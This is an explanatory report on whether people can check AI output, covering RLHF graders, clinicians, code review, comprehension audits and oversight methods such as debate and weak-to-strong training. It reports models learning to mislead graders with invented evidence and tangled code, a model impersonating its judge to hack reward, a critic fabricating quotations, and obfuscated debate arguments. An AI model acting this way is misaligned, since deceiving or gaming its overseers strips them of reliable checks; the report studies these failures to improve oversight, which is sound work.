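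Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study, another Fields medallist, fears that mathematicians will lose direct experience of understanding mathematics, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports. Formal proofs don't address this concern. Tao also values the slow process of discovery, including its dead ends. In *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, the philosopher Schliesser (2026) connects Tao's remarks with *epistemic opacity*, the inability to follow the steps from a question to an answer in reasonable time. Mathematicians who work through a problem learn which methods are likely to help with the next one, but they can't learn this from a bare certificate.

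Prasad's own examples show a similar drawback in medicine. Because no theory explains which cancers respond to ibrutinib, doctors can't confidently infer from a successful trial in one cancer whether the drug will help in another, so they have to test it again.

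## How well people judge AI answers they cannot fully check

In most of the cases so far, people could check the machine's answer with something other than human judgement, such as a medical record, an endgame table, a measurement or Lean. Most of the text and code that language models write gets no such check. Somebody reads it and decides whether to accept it, often within minutes. To measure how well people do this, researchers ask them to grade answers that the researchers already know to be right or wrong.

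### Training a model to win approval

Companies train language models partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People rate a sample of answers, and developers train a second program, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings. They then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher predicted ratings. The procedure rewards whatever the raters like, so if they can't spot a kind of error, the training does nothing to remove it and may even favour it.

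Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether such training makes wrong answers harder to catch. They used two tasks:

- **Reading.** The model received a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The graders were 35 experienced readers, who had the passage in front of them and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
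- **Programming.** The model wrote a program to solve a set problem. The graders were ten students who knew the programming language. They had ten minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and they could run it on inputs of their choice.

The researchers had reliable answers for both the reading questions and the programming problems. Several people had answered each reading question without a time limit, and the programming problems came with an average of 34 tests each.

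For the reading task, the team trained one model on predicted ratings of similar arguments and another on general ratings from a public website where people compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests. A pilot study had shown that graders mostly try two or three simple inputs, so this reward was a reasonable approximation of human approval.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Grading decisions that were wrong | Wrong answers that graders approved |
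|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% before, 58.5% after | 41.0% before, 65.1% after |
| Reading, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 40.8% before, 48.2% after | 46.7% before, 70.2% after |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% before, 45.7% after | 29.6% before, 47.9% after |

The models' true accuracy hardly changed. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it missed can't explain the increase. In the first row, graders choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

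The graders put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' answers. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both times, and in the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. But the answers had changed. The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, and its wrong programs could pass every test a grader wrote, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

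The readers' main problem was time. The passages averaged about 5,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model processes, or roughly 3,750 English words. Reading one at 250 words a minute takes 15 minutes, but the readers had three. Besides being short of time, the programmers struggled to follow the tangled code, so they tested its output instead, using the kind of simple input that training had prepared the model to handle.

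### What critics found in the training code

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and found that the software cut each passage off after about 480 tokens during training. Another language model judged the remaining text insufficient to answer the question in 86 to 88% of cases. The reward model was never given the passage. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and could raise its reward only by making its answers sound right.

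The critics then repeated the training with general chatbot ratings, using a newer model that reasoned before answering and was given the whole passage. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy in the original experiment had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model and cut the passages short again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference between the two experiments. In the programming task, the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have favoured dense code.

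According to Chandna and colleagues, the original paper's first author replied that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids that the reward model lacked.

This criticism weakens the claim about what causes the problem more than the claim about people. Nobody has repeated the part with human graders, who approved about two thirds of the wrong answers with the passage in front of them. But the experiment no longer supports the conclusion that ordinary training makes models misleading. It shows what can happen when a model can't find the right answer and is still rewarded for a persuasive one. That could also happen outside a faulty experiment, whenever a question is too hard for the model and the rater can't tell that the answer is wrong.

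The critics accept the general risk, and one of them, Micah Carroll, had also co-written a paper on it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) argues that training a model on users' approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, gives it an incentive to manipulate the users who are vulnerable to manipulation.

### How approval can rise while errors get through

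Training for approval can help or do harm. To see how it can help, suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and a grader catches 60% of the errors. The grader rejects 120 wrong answers and approves the other 80, along with all 800 correct answers. Of the 880 approved answers, 9.1% are wrong, compared with 20% without the grader, so the review is well worth having.

The 60% is an average over different kinds of errors. Suppose 120 of the errors are obvious and the grader catches 90% of them, or 108, while the other 80 are subtle and the grader catches 15%, or 12. The developer then trains the model to win more approvals. Obvious errors lose the most approvals, so assume that training removes all of them. The result depends on what the model produces instead.

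| | Correct answers | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Approved | Wrong answers among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 800 | 120 | 80 | 880 | 80 (9.1%) |
| All obvious errors become correct answers | 920 | 0 | 80 | 988 | 68 (6.9%) |
| Half become correct, half become subtle errors | 860 | 0 | 140 | 979 | 119 (12.2%) |
| All become subtle errors | 800 | 0 | 200 | 970 | 170 (17.5%) |

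The approval rate rises from 88% to at least 97% in every version, so a developer who watches only approvals will conclude that training worked each time. But the approved answers become more reliable only if training turns at least 95 of the 120 obvious errors into correct answers. In the half-and-half version, the model improves from 80% correct to 86%, but its approved answers are less reliable than before.

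A model that can learn the right answers will probably correct many of its errors, as the model with the full passages did. If it can't learn them, it has only the other route.

Selection can have the same effect without any training. Suppose a user asks for a new answer after every rejection, the model keeps getting the same 200 questions wrong, and each wrong attempt independently has a 40% chance of being approved. The user will have approved 80 wrong answers after one attempt, 128 after two and about 157 after three. By then, about 16% of the approved answers are wrong, although neither the model nor the user's grading has changed.

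### Doctors who read the error and missed it

US medical boards hold doctors responsible for any harm from their use of AI, which assumes that doctors can tell when its output is wrong. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026), a doctor's newsletter, describes two recent studies that cast doubt on that assumption.

In a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, junior clinicians read medical information from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, in simulated encounters. They caught 15.8% of its *hallucinations*, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Thirteen percent of the clinicians caught none, and the group did no better when the stakes for the patient were higher. If the grader in the example above caught errors at this rate, about 168 of the 200 wrong answers would get through, and 17.4% of the approved answers would be wrong, which is barely better than with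 no review.

The other study is a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, with doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Those who saw error-prone recommendations from a language model were 76% accurate, compared with 90% in the control group. Ashoo adds that neither the training nor access to standard medical references made a difference. But if every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show that training made no difference, only that the problem persists after it. The course may still have reduced the problem.

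Students seem to be at risk too. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 medical students to get correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while the correct ones brought no significant improvement. With so few students, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, but relying on the explanations is still a clear risk for students who can't tell the two kinds apart.

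None of these studies involved a perception gap, because the false statement was on the screen in ordinary medical language. A junior clinician may not have known it was false, but the doctors in the *NEJM AI* trial could look things up, and many still followed the model. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking *automation bias*. It differs from the report's three gaps because the person has a way to check and doesn't use it.

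The bias gets worse because a proper check can take longer than the original task. Ashoo divides the check into three steps. A doctor has to confirm that the cited sources exist and contain the claimed information, then that the answer takes account of their limits, and finally that the conclusion follows from all the sources together and suits the particular patient. Looking up a citation is quick, but completing all three steps means reading the evidence and reaching a conclusion independently, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

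Such a check would find many problems. In another 2026 study that Ashoo cites, medical assessments by GPT-5 and two older models had evidence support rates of only 60 to 65%.

### Researchers who already knew the question

People judge much better when they have spent months on the same problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an *agent*, a language model that can run programs and carry out long tasks by itself. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data a model was trained on. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full web access. It couldn't look up the findings because the original papers weren't public. The researchers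 who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would a conference submission.

| | Personas | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Grader's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both overall scores mean rejection. The agent had done all the engineering and run hundreds of experiments, but it had tested its best ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too early. One paper concluded from a few failed attempts that no method of that kind could work, which Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called "a huge leap".

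The graders found these flaws even though the papers were hard to understand. The first versions were so unclear that the team asked the agent to rewrite them. David Africa, who graded the other paper, still found the text so dense and full of qualifications that it often obscured what the agent had done. The graders could still reach a confident verdict because they knew which experiments would answer the question and could see that these were missing.

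Ordinary reviewers have neither that knowledge nor the days that the grading took. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. The faulty reading experiment had also passed peer review at a major conference. Its critics noticed the problem only when they ran the code and saw that the model answered with the same letter almost every time.

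The study has weaknesses. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Both papers were also bad, so the experiment can't show whether the same graders would recognise a good one, especially one that answered the question in a way they hadn't thought of. Years of experience may not be enough for that, since the experts who misjudged strange chess moves and the entanglement experiment were experienced too.

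### Too much to read or too hard to follow

All of these graders had a limited number of answers to judge. At work, the answers keep coming, which creates a different problem.

Suppose a company's agents write a million words of reports. At 250 words a minute, one person would need about 67 hours to read them, or more than eight eight-hour working days, without checking any sources. More people can solve this problem of *volume*. Ten readers who divide the reports equally would each finish in less than seven hours.

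Adding reviewers doesn't help when an answer is too difficult for any of them to check. If one mathematician can't follow a proof, ten equally good mathematicians probably can't either, and giving each of them a tenth of it won't help. One way to tell whether the problem is difficulty or the amount of work is to ask whether more time, or more reviewers of the same ability, would fix it.

Dividing the work makes contradictions harder to catch. If two statements at random places in the million words contradict each other, there is only about a one in ten chance that the same reader sees both. Length alone can therefore make a text hard to check, because no single reader knows all of it.

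### A software company that doubled its output

Developers at software companies usually submit each change to a program as a *pull request*, which colleagues can read, comment on and approve before it becomes part of the product. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized company told its developers to use AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

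The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers went from an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Only part of this increase was due to AI. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect, which is more cautious and compares developers with colleagues in the same month, is a factor of 1.46.

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI program reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

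These percentages make it look as if people reviewed less, but they reviewed more. Here is roughly what happened for every 100 pull requests that the company used to produce:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People looked at more than twice as many changes as before, and nine times as many went through without a person looking at them. The typical reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have reached the limit of how much careful reviewing they could do. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

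So far, the company's records show no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to fix a bug soon after an AI-written change than to add a new feature. These measures don't show that much of the human review had been unnecessary, because they don't cover security holes, service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues treat them as evidence only against a sudden decline. Also, a reviewer who approved a change without a comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong.

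Developers elsewhere describe similar pressure, and *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. In its survey, developers who used AI to help with reviewing found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't. One company it mentions, StrongDM, tells its agents that people must not review the code.

### An audit of what people understand

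AI companies now face this problem with the code and experiments behind their own models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying he barely looks at raw code anymore. The paper proposes that companies regularly test whether anyone still understands the work.

In a *comprehension audit*, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as a new training method or a finished experiment, and study it without telling the team responsible. They then call the team to a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence, where the team has to explain how it designed the work, how the work behaves and why it made its decisions. The team may use AI to find and display documents, but not to come up with answers. Different members can answer different questions, but if nobody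 can answer an important one, the company has to pause every release that depends on the work until the team understands it.

The auditors can check only a sample. If a share p of all the work would fail and they pick n pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to 58%, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99%. A sample like this can reveal that a company has broadly lost track of its work, but it is a poor way to find a single experiment that nobody understood.

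The proposed test also measures understanding rather than correctness. A team could explain a program clearly and still share the mistake that went into it. People who have to explain their work will probably check it more carefully, and Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable did more checking. But Bodkin and colleagues know of no AI company that makes such a test a condition for continuing, so there are no results yet.

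### Whether volume is the earlier problem

Bodkin and colleagues base their proposal on a prediction that the amount of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand.

For software, the evidence mostly supports this. At the company with the doubled target, the load per reviewer rose by about 100%. The extra effort per change seems much smaller. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The number of rounds is a crude measure of difficulty, and the two figures come from different sources, but they are far enough apart to suggest that volume is the larger problem for now.

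In some fields, difficulty limited people's ability to check work before length did, so the general claim is wrong. The 517-move chess win from 2006 takes only a few minutes to play through, and at about 400 words a page, a person could read the words of OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper in less than five hours. The audit proposal itself makes an exception for work of this kind. Teams don't have to explain a model's behavior beyond what the industry generally understands, so companies would still approve models that no expert can fully explain.

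The claim also depends on people catching errors when the work is readable and there is a manageable amount of it. The junior clinicians missed 84% of the hallucinations, even though they didn't have to read a million words or follow an obscure proof. Hiring more reviewers would do little to catch errors that most reviewers overlook. If each reviewer independently caught 15.8% of the errors, finding more than half would take five reviewers, but reviewers with the same training tend to miss the same things.

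A company could measure how much volume, difficulty and misplaced trust each contribute to missed errors by planting known errors in its own code. Some reviewers would get them in their normal queue, and others would get a single change and as much time as they wanted. If only the first group missed an error, the cause would be volume. If both groups missed it, the cause would be difficulty or misplaced trust. Warning a third group that the change contained an error could help separate those two causes.

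## Checking stronger work with the help of other machines

Graders who work alone miss many errors, but the right procedure can let a person check a claim about something they cannot perceive at all. Suppose a colour-blind person has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them. A friend claims that the balls differ. The colour-blind person can test this as follows:

1. Show the friend one ball, then hide both balls behind their back.
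2. Toss a coin in secret. On heads, swap the balls. On tails, leave them as they are.
3. Show a ball from the same hand again and ask whether it is a different one.
4. Repeat this n times.

A friend who sees the colours will always answer correctly. If the balls were identical, the friend would have to guess, and would get all n answers right with probability 1/2ⁿ. That is about one in a thousand after 10 rounds and one in a million after 20.

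This is compatible with the rule that an observer must give the same verdict on inputs it cannot tell apart. The colour-blind person still can't judge the colour of any one ball. Their verdict depends only on whether the friend's answers match the coin tosses, and they can perceive both.

The test shows only that the friend can detect some difference between the balls. That difference might be a scratch or a smell, and the test doesn't show whether it matters. The test also fails if the friend can see the person's arms move during a swap. The same procedure could show that a network distinguishes the vase photograph from its altered copy, but not that it classifies the copy as a cat.

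### A weak checker and a far stronger prover

The ball test is a simple *interactive proof*. A *prover* with unlimited computing power tries to convince a *verifier* who has limited computing power and doesn't trust the prover. The procedure has to be *complete*, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and *sound*, meaning that no prover can get a false claim accepted, except with a small probability.

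The verifier can use random questions to check a calculation that is far too long to repeat. For example, the formula g(x, y) = 3x + y + 2xy has the values 0, 1, 3 and 6 for the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1, so the sum is 10. A dishonest prover might claim that it is 12. Both sides keep only remainders after division by 101.

1. The verifier asks for the sum over y alone, written as a formula in x. The true formula is g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 8x + 1.
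2. The verifier sets x to 0 and then to 1 in the prover's formula and adds the results. The true formula gives 1 + 9 = 10, which would expose the lie. The prover therefore sends a false one, such as 10x + 1, which gives 1 + 11 = 12.
3. The verifier picks a random x from 0 to 100, say 5. The false formula gives 51.
4. The verifier works out g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 15 + 26 = 41 and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false claim goes undetected for at most one of the 101 possible values of x. With 50 variables instead of two, the sum has about 10¹⁵ terms, but the verifier needs only 50 rounds, one for each variable, and a single evaluation of g at the end. If g is linear in each variable and the calculation uses a prime near a billion instead of 101, a false claim goes undetected with probability at most about 1 in 20 million.

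In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved which yes-or-no questions a weak verifier can check with such methods, a result written IP = PSPACE. They are exactly the questions that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, meaning an amount that grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the question. This holds even if the computer would need an astronomical amount of time. One such question is whether a player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves.

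The theorem requires a question in exact mathematical form, and nobody can turn an everyday question such as "Is this a good treatment plan?" into a formula like g. The verifier must also carry out its steps without mistakes, and the prover may need more computing power than anyone has. Researchers working on *scalable oversight*, the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors, therefore replace the exact final check with the judgement of a person or a weaker model.

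### Debate in front of a judge

In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two equally capable models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. The judge picks a winner, and in training the winning model gets the reward. The researchers hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

A debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a long program. One model writes it, and another claims that one of the functions returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model traces the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, which depends on how a software library behaves. The remaining question is which version of the library the company has installed, and a person can look that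 up without reading the program.

Studies usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as that judge.

The results from 2024 were mixed. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues let the debaters read a passage that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped weaker judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested tasks in which the judge saw everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Part of the benefit in the hidden-passage studies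 probably came from debaters quoting text that the judge lacked, rather than from helping the judge reason. Consultancy also looked worse than it needed to, because the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, such as mirror life, then read an exchange and chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each took three turns of at most 100 words. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic.

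| Procedure | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, individual verdicts | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate are statistically significant, but the result for individuals is weaker than it looks. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people who started well below chance. If they had all chosen their answers by coin toss after the debate, about 50% would have been right, so random switching could explain more than half of the gain. The difference between 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy also has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

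Voting looks more promising, and a discussion among the judges after the debate added nothing. Judgements that people made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were also more accurate, with 75% correct, compared with 61.3% of all judgements in the same sample.

Debate did not reliably make language models better judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A company that replaces human judges with a cheap model can't assume that debate will make the model more accurate.

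### One critique in place of a debate

A full debate may not be necessary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a simpler arrangement on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles:

1. A strong model, the *proposer*, writes a solution and argues for it.
2. Another copy of the same model, the *critic*, agrees or disagrees and gives its reasons.
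3. A weaker model, the judge, sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and labels the solution correct or incorrect.

Neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it would not have chosen. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. The table shows how much the score changed when the judge also heard from a critic.

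| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many correct solutions as before. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

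The pairings succeeded when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's points. In the failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critique to summarise. This explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule. It suggests that an easy test before relying on a critic would be to compare its accuracy with the judge's and see whether the judge verifies the critic's claims.

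According to Elasky and colleagues, critiques written by models have also helped people find flaws in summaries (Saunders and colleagues, 2022) and computer code (McAleese and colleagues, 2024). The models sometimes invented problems, though, so the person has to check the critique as well as the answer. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models wrote better critiques but produced answers that were harder to criticise.

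Some judges do better if the models advising them cooperate instead of competing. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their differences step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average, but made two stronger judges' results 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The comparison covers only one pair of advising models. The results probably differ because a weak judge finds an agreed line of reasoning easier to check than a dispute, while a stronger judge learns from the dispute.

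### Training a strong model on a weaker judge's labels

So far, the judge has only evaluated finished answers. Its verdicts can also serve as training data for the stronger model, even though some of them will be wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The method has four steps:

1. Train a small model on examples with correct labels.
2. Have it label new examples, including some it gets wrong.
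3. Train a larger model on those labels.
4. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, as a comparison.

The results show how much of the gap between the weak supervisor and the comparison model the student, the larger model from step 3, has closed:

share recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the comparison model 80%, the student has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap, or 60%. Burns and colleagues showed that a weak supervisor can draw out abilities that the stronger model already has. This can work when the supervisor's mistakes are irregular and therefore hard to imitate. If the mistakes follow a pattern, a capable student can learn it.

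Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) show both the benefit and the danger in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model from Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the average verdict was the reward. In the debate version, the model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution.

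| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

The judge solved only 66.7% of such problems itself, so both students outperformed it. By the formula above, they recovered about 56% of the gap without the critic and 76% with it. (Kenton and colleagues measure from the 72.6% instead, which gives the critic 45% of what was left to gain.)

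The results after the peak matter more than the two-point difference. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and about 90% of its solutions contained such text by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The same failure occurs in training for human approval, but here the grader was a machine. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is valuable because a developer who has no correct answers to compare with can't tell when to stop training.

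The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a length limit, it won almost every dispute by writing long critiques, so the team required critiques to be 50 to 150 words long. But a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. When the team deliberately weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and claimed that the solution was based on a misreading of the problem. Letting the first model reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. The experiment covers only mathematics with known final answers, and the team doesn't know whether the benefit would carry over to questions without them.

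### Breaking a question into parts

People can also check more if someone divides the work into pieces small enough for them. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes explained a method called *iterated amplification*:

1. A person answers many small questions, and a model learns to imitate the answers.
2. The person splits a harder question into parts, gives those to the model and combines the results.
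3. A second model learns to imitate the person and the first model working together.
4. The second model takes over the parts of still harder questions, and so on.

If every question splits into five parts, the fourth model imitates 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 small pieces of human work. Nobody has to understand the whole answer, as long as each piece is correct and the pieces together answer the original question.

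*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a single round of such splitting with people. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, divided each question into an average of about nine parts. It answered each part, rated its confidence in the answer, and passed any part rated below 0.8 to a person. It then combined all the answers. The test used questions on which the model had been least confident.

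Compared with people answering alone, accuracy was 10 percentage points higher on questions that required looking up facts, 25 points higher on questions about long texts, and almost 42 points lower on graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from a small number of questions, because the whole test had only 122, taken from eight collections.

The method did not help people detect deception, and more data would not fix this. Given a conversation in which an AI might be behaving deceptively while giving gardening advice, the model produced questions about gardening. None were about whether the AI was deceptive, so people could answer them all correctly and still have no basis for a verdict. Someone has to check whether the smaller questions cover the original one, and that can require understanding the whole problem.

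### Flaws that neither side can find

Both debate and amplification assume that somebody can find a mistake if there is one. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people debated physics problems under rules designed for AI, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano call these *obfuscated arguments*.

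Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime and splits this into two claims, that it has no factor below some number X and that it has none above X other than itself. The honest debater knows that at least one of these must be false, but can't say which without learning something about the factors. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge for long, since the honest debater could explain that testing whether a number is prime is much easier than factoring it. They found no comparable giveaway in the physics arguments.

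Such an argument is easy to build. The dishonest debater keeps adding relevant claims, each of which would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. Ten such claims together can support almost any conclusion. About five of them are likely to be false, but the debater doesn't need to know which.

As in a comprehension audit, a small sample rarely finds a single mistake. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least 100 steps are false, ten random checks of a failed argument will find a false step at least 65% of the time. Long arguments are therefore much easier to trust when they don't depend on every step being true.

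The original theory of debate avoided this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. With such debaters, a limited judge can settle the same PSPACE questions that an interactive proof can. Barnes and Christiano conclude that with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources.

One reply is to make the debaters write out the complete argument in steps a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe an earlier protocol of this type, doubly-efficient debate, which lets an honest debater win without enormous computing power. For the long program in the earlier example, the author would have to document how and why every piece works. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person can judge may be far too long to produce, even when the model's own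 calculation is short.

The main alternative is *prover-estimator debate*, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed so that the honest side doesn't have to locate the flaw:

1. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each of them a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one and says whether its probability is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach something a person can judge.

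To win, the prover has to point out a specific error in the estimator's probabilities. If it has hidden a flaw that it can't find, it can't identify which probability is wrong, so on average it gains nothing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can prevent such gains with computing effort comparable to the prover's.

The drawback is that some correct arguments also lose. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts have little effect on the conclusion's probability. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 1,000 independent steps are all true. If each step has a probability of 99.99%, the conclusion has a probability of about 90%. At 99.9% each, it drops to 37%. A conclusion that needs only three of five independent pieces of evidence is more stable. If each piece has a probability of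 90%, the conclusion has a probability of 99%, and lowering each to 85% still leaves 97%.

A long mathematical proof is about as unstable as an argument can be, so Lean, which checks every step, suits it much better than the protocol does. The protocol could be useful for arguments about medicine or policy if they rest on enough independent evidence, but the theorem doesn't show how often they do. An early version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

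### When people and models make different mistakes

All of these methods use machines to improve someone's judgement. A more modest approach is to let people and machines judge separately and then combine their judgements. If they make different mistakes, the combination could be more accurate than either alone, an effect researchers call *complementarity*.

Xu and colleagues measured this with more than 420 people and 1,886 questions about general knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. On the 952 questions used for the main comparison, GPT-5-mini was 68.9% accurate, and the majority answer of several people was 49.9% accurate. The people were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, so always choosing the better of the two answers would have given about 78% accuracy. The best practical rule, which chose between the answers by confidence, reached 69.3%.

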